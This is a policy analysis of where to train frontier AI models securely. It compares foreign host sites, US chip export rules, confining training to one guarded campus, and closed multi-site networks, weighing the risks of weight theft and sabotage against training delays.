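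Estonia's backup site in Luxembourg is only a modest precedent for training frontier models abroad. Luxembourg has little motive to read Estonia's records, and Estonia still has the originals, so its government could keep operating if it lost the site. An unreleased frontier model would be much more tempting to a host country, and a one-gigawatt training site would depend on the host for far more power.

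Host governments also sometimes violate treaties. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police forced their way into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president, although international law plainly forbids this. Mexico cut diplomatic relations and sued. If a host secretly copied a model, however, the laboratory's government might never learn of the violation, and no court could ensure that the host deleted every copy of the weights.

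### US export conditions

The United States controls the chips for these sites more tightly than the models that will run on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued its current UAE rule in July 2026. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies receive advanced chips without a license. The list includes OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and five other US companies, as well as G42 and its affiliate Core42. Other recipients in the UAE need a license unless they are added to the list.

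The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027 unless the firms become US companies first, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Becoming US companies would give US authorities more legal control over the owner of the chips, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

The rule covers who may receive the chips and for what purpose, but it sets no standard for guards, construction or network isolation. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Its announcement did not give details of those requirements, so outsiders can't judge whether they would stop a determined host.

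BIS has set security standards for foreign data centers before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a program that let exporters ship chips to approved data centers abroad if the centers met high standards of physical and computer security. A published standard like this would at least let outside experts look for gaps in it.

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send chips to any data center they know will provide significant computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and BIS counts data centers together if they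 are linked to work as one system.

The same rule removed a January 2025 export control on model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as covering unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS had told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce the control, so removing it has little immediate effect. But the removal leaves the decision to send a frontier model abroad largely to the company, unless another restriction applies.

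Saudi Arabia has long been in a country group for which BIS requires chip licenses. Ordinary buyers in Norway and India have not needed them, although the restrictions on Chinese customers apply there too.

### The dispute over overseas campuses

Supporters of foreign sites argue that electricity is scarce at US sites, while Gulf governments can offer land, gas and solar power, and the money to build. They also argue that the projects give the United States influence. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in US data centers, and the US made it a Major Defense Partner in 2024. The two governments promised to check customers and take measures against chip diversion, and BIS keeps an export-control officer in the UAE.

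There is also a good argument that the host government would lose too much by seizing a cluster. It could expect to lose access to new chips, spare parts and software support, and some of its military cooperation with the United States. Its data center business would suffer too, because few foreign customers would trust it again.

Critics reply that these penalties apply to open seizure and would do little to deter a theft that nobody could prove. Most of the published promises are about keeping chips from China, and a host could keep all of these promises and still copy a model for itself. Enforcement also becomes harder as the sites grow. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost about $38 billion at full size. If the US government cut off the site's chip supply, it would hurt OpenAI and Oracle as well as G42.

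Both sides have a point, but they are mostly addressing different risks. The alliance is a real safeguard against the host seizing the hardware or openly helping China. It protects the weights much less, because the host could copy them without visibly breaking the alliance, and none of the defenses above reliably stops a government with physical access and years to prepare. Norway is a safer choice than most because it is a NATO member with independent courts, but its government would still have custody of the site.

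A laboratory can limit the damage from theft by choosing what it sends abroad. Models already on public sale are the best candidates, because a state that stole one would gain less than from an unreleased model. A frontier training run is the worst candidate, because its checkpoints hold the company's newest weights and would be within the host's reach for months.

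## Whether security justifies keeping training on one campus

Keeping frontier training in the home country avoids exposure to a foreign host government, but the long fiber links between domestic sites remain. A laboratory could avoid those links by confining every run that uses its most sensitive weights to one campus. It would then no longer depend on encryptors to protect traffic on public routes from a state attacker. However, this would limit the size of its runs and keep its most valuable work at one well-known location.

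### What counts as one facility

Thiergart and colleagues put each weight enclave in "a single physical facility", but they don't make clear whether that can mean a whole gigawatt campus, which has many buildings joined by fiber. They require a secure zone to be continuously enclosed by walls, floor and ceiling, which suggests that an enclave must fit in one building. But they also set rules for enclave traffic between buildings. Those rules could mean that an enclave may span several buildings, or they could cover only traffic going to the outer network.

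Definitions of a campus from outside the security field are too loose to help. Li and colleagues describe buildings in one Meta region as tens of kilometers apart, up to about 100. Epoch AI's 10-kilometer rule of thumb doesn't account for who controls the land between buildings.

For security purposes, a campus could mean continuous land that the laboratory controls, where every training cable runs inside the fence and guards can reach any point within five minutes, the response time in the draft SL5 standard. Guards driving at 60 kilometers per hour from one central post could cover a campus about 10 kilometers across.

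Short cables on a fenced campus are much easier to protect than long ones. They need no amplifier huts, and staff can inspect every meter. Anyone digging inside the fence without a work order is an intruder, whereas a spy digging beside a public highway can pass for a repair worker. At the price assumed earlier for hardened conduit, 10 kilometers would cost about $5 million, less than 1% of the cost of running it between Wisconsin and Atlanta. The laboratory could also run the cables through enclosed corridors between its halls, so that they never left the secure zone.

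A fence around a campus protects a laboratory less if a competitor also works inside it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. A laboratory on a shared campus would need its own buildings, switches and guards, and only the part it occupied alone would count as its campus for security purposes.

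Military bases might offer better-guarded land. Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* describes leases for AI data centers on Air Force installations, mainly for commercial use. A laboratory would still have to negotiate who guarded the site and who could enter it.

### How large one campus can be

This autumn, Amazon's New Carlisle site overtook Colossus 2 as the AI data center with the most power. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates from November 2026, which cover computing equipment but not cooling. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

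| Campus | Main user | Power in November 2026 | Planned power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | Not among the five largest plans |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI and Microsoft | Below 824 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | Under construction | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
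| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Under construction | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

Developers have proposed much larger campuses. SpaceX has requested up to 6 gigawatts for a site in Cochise County, Arizona, which Elon Musk named Colossus 3 on November 27, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). Arizona's attorney general has asked the county to delay its December 9 vote on the project. The developer Crusoe says it designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts. If even one campus of this size opened by 2030, its user could keep very large training runs there with little sacrifice.

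### The price in computing and time

The amount of computing in a training run is:

**operations = chips' peak speed × share of that speed achieved × seconds**

Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster has a peak speed of 2 × 10^22 operations per second. At 30% of that speed, it would perform about 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days. One gigawatt of the same equipment would perform 5 × 10^27 in the same time, roughly ten times as many as Grok 4's training run, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known.

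The computing used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a laboratory limited to a fraction of the computing its rivals use falls behind by:

**delay in years = log(rivals' computing ÷ laboratory's computing) ÷ log(5)**

A tenfold gap gives a delay of 1.4 years, but only if rivals can put 10 gigawatts into one run, which none can do yet. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, they would reach 5 × 10^27 operations around the end of 2026 and 5 × 10^28 around the spring of 2028. One gigawatt is therefore only now becoming a constraint, and the full 1.4-year delay would come later.

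#### Campuses compared with expected runs

Campuses are growing too, so a fixed limit of one gigawatt is probably too pessimistic. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates how much power the largest pretraining runs (the basic training on text) will use each year. A model typically trains on equipment available at the end of the year before its release, so the table compares each run with the largest campus at that time.

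| Year of model | Nesov's estimate for the run | Largest campus at the end of the previous year | Delay from confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 0.63 GW | None |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 1.04 GW | None |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 1.53 GW | 5 months |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 2.26 GW | 6 months |

The delays assume that the laboratory has the largest campus to itself. With only half of it, the laboratory would lose about another five months. The figures for runs are informed guesses. The last row could improve if a developer started a larger site soon, because a gigawatt campus takes about two years to build.

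Other forecasts make training on a single campus look more feasible. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s. Its current projections are that one campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will have the equivalent of 3.5 million by November 2027, and Hyperion 3.7 million by January 2028. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, that a leading run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. Four gigawatts is less than twice the power planned for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028.

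Campuses appear to have almost kept pace with training runs. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The total computation used in a run has grown faster, partly because runs have become longer, by 1.4-fold a year on Epoch AI's estimate. The computing speed a run needs has therefore grown about 3.6-fold a year.

This near balance may not last. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer once they reach about nine months, which could happen around 2027, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. Companies would then need to increase computing speed 5-fold each year to stay on trend. If the largest campus's computing speed still grew 3.3-fold a year, keeping training on one campus would add about three months of delay each year.

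#### Better chips

A laboratory can get more computing from a full campus by replacing its chips. By Nesov's figures, a rack of NVIDIA's Rubin chips does 3.5 times as much computing as a GB200 rack and uses 1.6 times as much power. Replacing every rack would therefore give about 2.2 times as much computing for the same power, equal to six months of growth.

That would help the laboratory reach a given level of computing sooner, but rivals can buy the same chips, so it would not close the gap with them. The racks for one gigawatt would also cost about $15 billion at Epoch AI's prices, though the laboratory could move its old racks to a less sensitive site.

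Chips also improve too slowly to make up for a campus's fixed power supply. According to Epoch AI, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months, while its computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a campus with fixed power would need more than six years to increase its computing capacity tenfold.

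#### Longer runs

Extending a run from 100 days to nine months would give 2.7 times as much computing, which equals about seven and a half months of growth. But the run would finish almost six months later, so the laboratory would gain less than two months overall. A thief would also have more time to steal a checkpoint.

#### Work that can happen elsewhere

Only work that needs sensitive weights has to stay on the campus. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest of the spending included experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

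This suggests that one campus could handle OpenAI's final run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total computing at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with about half going to research and development. If final runs used 9.6% of that half, they would average about 90 megawatts over a year, or about 330 megawatts if concentrated in 100 days. The higher figure is close to Nesov's separate estimate for 2026 models and about a third of the power at New Carlisle.

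Some of the remaining work has to stay on the campus because it needs the new model's weights. This includes generating training data with the model and running its attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, but not small experiments. A laboratory that used the model to automate research would also have to run it there, and this could eventually take more power than training.

### The case for confinement

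When training stays on one campus, its cables never leave guarded land, so spies can't tap them from outside. The laboratory also doesn't have to manage keys for hundreds of long-distance encryptors. One guard force can watch the perimeter, and one set of hardware limits can cap all outgoing data traffic.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* goes further, proposing fortress-like data centers modeled, like the SL5 draft's Red Zones, on secure government rooms. Armed guards control entry to these rooms, some of which are underground. One such data center would be much easier to build than 23, particularly while few contractors have experience building secure facilities at this scale.

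However, a state might not need to attack the long link. It could recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery, and a laboratory would face both risks on a single campus too. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes how an engineer at Google took more than 500 documents about chip design. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that components from existing supply chains could bring hidden Chinese sabotage or surveillance tools into a data center, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

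How much confinement helps therefore depends on the laboratory's other defenses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a long link adds a 2% yearly chance of theft and all other routes together add 10%. Removing the link would lower the total from 11.8% to 10%. If the laboratory first cut the other routes to 1%, removing the link would lower the total from 3% to 1%. The FAR.AI talk warned that laboratories were not on track to have SL5 available. If so, most of them would gain more by fixing their other weaknesses first than by giving up much computing to avoid long links.

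Confining training to one campus may still be worthwhile now because, for a model that fits there anyway, the laboratory loses little beyond the convenience of moving work between sites.

### The case for closed networks with several sites

A closed network between campuses lets a laboratory train a larger model sooner by drawing power from wherever it is available. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join clusters across regions. Companies will probably build these links anyway for flexibility and reliability, so a laboratory could focus on protecting them.

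Some of the engineering case for several sites is already out of date. In May 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that energy and grid constraints prevent a single site from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one synchronized run. But Nesov cites Stargate Abilene as having 800,000 compute dies, or about 400,000 GPUs with two dies each. Li and colleagues' argument is stronger for the next generation of models, which they expect to require millions of GPUs.

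For a laboratory whose main concern is its lead over a rival, the trade-off can be written as a simple test. If a theft would erase the whole lead, confinement is worthwhile when:

**reduction in the chance of theft × length of the lead > delay from confinement**

With a one-year lead and a five-month delay, confining training to one campus would have to reduce the chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points to be worth the delay. A well-encrypted link between campuses probably adds far less risk than that, so by this measure a closed network would be the better choice for a model that needed two campuses.

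The test leaves out harms that don't depend on who is ahead. A thief could use the model for attacks, or sell copies to groups that could never have trained one. A government might also accept a five-month delay for a model with dangerous military uses, particularly if its rivals were much further behind.

More sites also create more work for the defenders. Every site needs vetted staff, guards and equal protection for its management systems. Splitting the cluster evenly over ten sites would raise the number of spare servers needed to cover week-long repairs from 168 to about 230, because no site could borrow quickly from another.

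A common security standard is also harder to maintain at ten sites than at one. A local manager under pressure to restart a run might allow an unapproved repair that weakens the security of the whole run. A closed network is therefore a reasonable alternative only for a laboratory that can regularly inspect every site and disconnect any that fails.

### One campus for the most capable models

A laboratory could train only the models whose theft would do the most damage on a single campus and train the rest on a closed network. Thiergart and colleagues already let each laboratory set capability thresholds above which a model needs SL5 protection, and the laboratory could use the same thresholds to decide which models to confine to one campus.

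This arrangement puts the strictest security where it matters most and leaves other sites available for experiments, older models and customer service. When the laboratory later released a confined model, it could send the weights to secure sites like those RAND has designed for running finished models. By then, the model might be less valuable to a thief because the laboratory would have a newer one.

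A laboratory has to choose where to train before it knows how capable the model will be. If a run on several sites produced a model above the threshold, every site would already have copies of the weights, and a spy might have recorded months of encrypted traffic. Moving the model to the secure campus would not undo that exposure.

The laboratory should therefore use a forecast, with a margin for error, to decide which runs to confine to the campus. It could confine any run that uses more computing than its most capable existing model required, or that tests new methods expected to produce a large improvement. It could also test checkpoints during training, but should treat those tests as a backup. Some confined models would turn out to be ordinary, which would waste space on the campus but would be much less serious than failing to confine a highly capable model.

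Commercial pressure could also weaken the threshold. The largest runs are the most likely to cross it and the most likely to need several campuses. A company that sets its own threshold could raise it whenever keeping a run on one campus became inconvenient. This would be harder if an outside body reviewed the threshold before each large run.

### What concentration makes worse

Keeping training on one campus makes sabotage more effective. The March 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf showed that an attacker can disable a site without destroying its computers. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fire suppression (Fortune, 2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* identifies the weapons as Shahed drones, which are cheap compared with the buildings they hit.

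US campuses are much farther from Iran, but an attacker could launch drones from nearby, as Ukraine did in June 2025 from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. A saboteur could also attack the substations that supply a campus, or the few places where its gas pipelines surface.

Nobody can hide a gigawatt campus. Epoch AI estimates the power of such sites from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and a foreign government has better satellites. Several smaller sites would be visible too, but an attacker would have to hit more of them. Keeping training on one campus also makes it easier for an intelligence service to find the laboratory's technicians and try to recruit them, because they work in one place.

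It is unclear who is responsible for protecting these sites in the United States. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the data center industry has no federal designation as critical infrastructure. No agency therefore has the job of analyzing new risks to it and coordinating with companies. Confining a frontier model to one campus would be easier to justify if the government had agreed in advance who would defend its airspace and power supply.

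#### The cost of losing a site

Replacing a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $24 billion at Epoch AI's prices for buildings and racks, and take about two years. If the chance of losing the campus were 1% a year (an invented figure), the average delay would be about eight days per year. The chance would have to be around 20% for the average to match the five-month delay that keeping training on one campus might cause in 2028.

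Averages understate the danger, though, because an adversary can choose when to attack. It might wait until the model was almost finished, or until a war in which the model would be useful. A laboratory with only one site would also lose all its chips if it lost that site. If it had ten equal sites, each with a 1% yearly chance of loss, the chance of losing at least one would be almost 10%, but losing one would leave it with 90% of its chips.

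A multi-site run can survive the loss of a site only if its software can continue without that site. Engineers would need to plan and rehearse this before an attack.

A single campus depends on one regional grid or, if it generates its own electricity, on one power plant and its fuel supply. Sites in different regions would rarely lose power together, but each adds its own outages, so a training run across them might stop more often, though for shorter periods.

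Offsite backups can prevent the worst loss. In the 2-trillion-weight example, a full checkpoint with the optimizer's data would take up about 12 TB, which staff could carry to a guarded vault on a few encrypted drives. If the campus burned down, the laboratory could resume from that copy elsewhere, though more slowly and perhaps with weaker security. It should agree on the emergency site in advance, because it would have little time to inspect one after losing its main campus.

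### Comparing the options

The table assumes equally careful staff and equipment under all three arrangements.

| | One campus for all frontier training | Closed network with several sites | One campus for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long links | None carry training traffic | Carry training traffic throughout the run | Carry it only for less sensitive models |
| Exits | One boundary to cap | One combined cap across every site | Strict cap on the campus, looser limits elsewhere |
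| Maintenance | One cleared workforce and one pool of spares | Cleared staff and spares at every site | Strictest repair rules on one campus only |
| Insiders | One workforce, with all sensitive models within its reach | More places to recruit, often with a full copy at each | Fewest people near the most sensitive weights |
| Loss of a site | Frontier training stops, perhaps for two years | Training can continue on fewer chips | The most sensitive work stops, but the rest continues |
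| Delay from limited power | About 5 to 6 months for the largest models of 2028 and 2029 | Little or none | The same, but only for confined models |

Confining only the most capable models to one campus looks best for a laboratory that expects a state to try to steal its weights. Through 2027 this may cause almost no delay, because the largest training runs should still fit on one campus. From 2028 the delay is harder to predict. It could stay near zero if a multi-gigawatt campus opens on time, or grow to a year or more if local opposition and power shortages stop campuses from expanding.

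A laboratory can't wait until 2028 to decide, because the campuses due to open that year are already under construction. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include radio shielding and other protections against leaking signals from the start, and they warn that a laboratory can't add them at short notice. If none of the campuses has a section built this way, a laboratory that wants to confine its most capable model in 2028 may have nowhere secure enough to put it.
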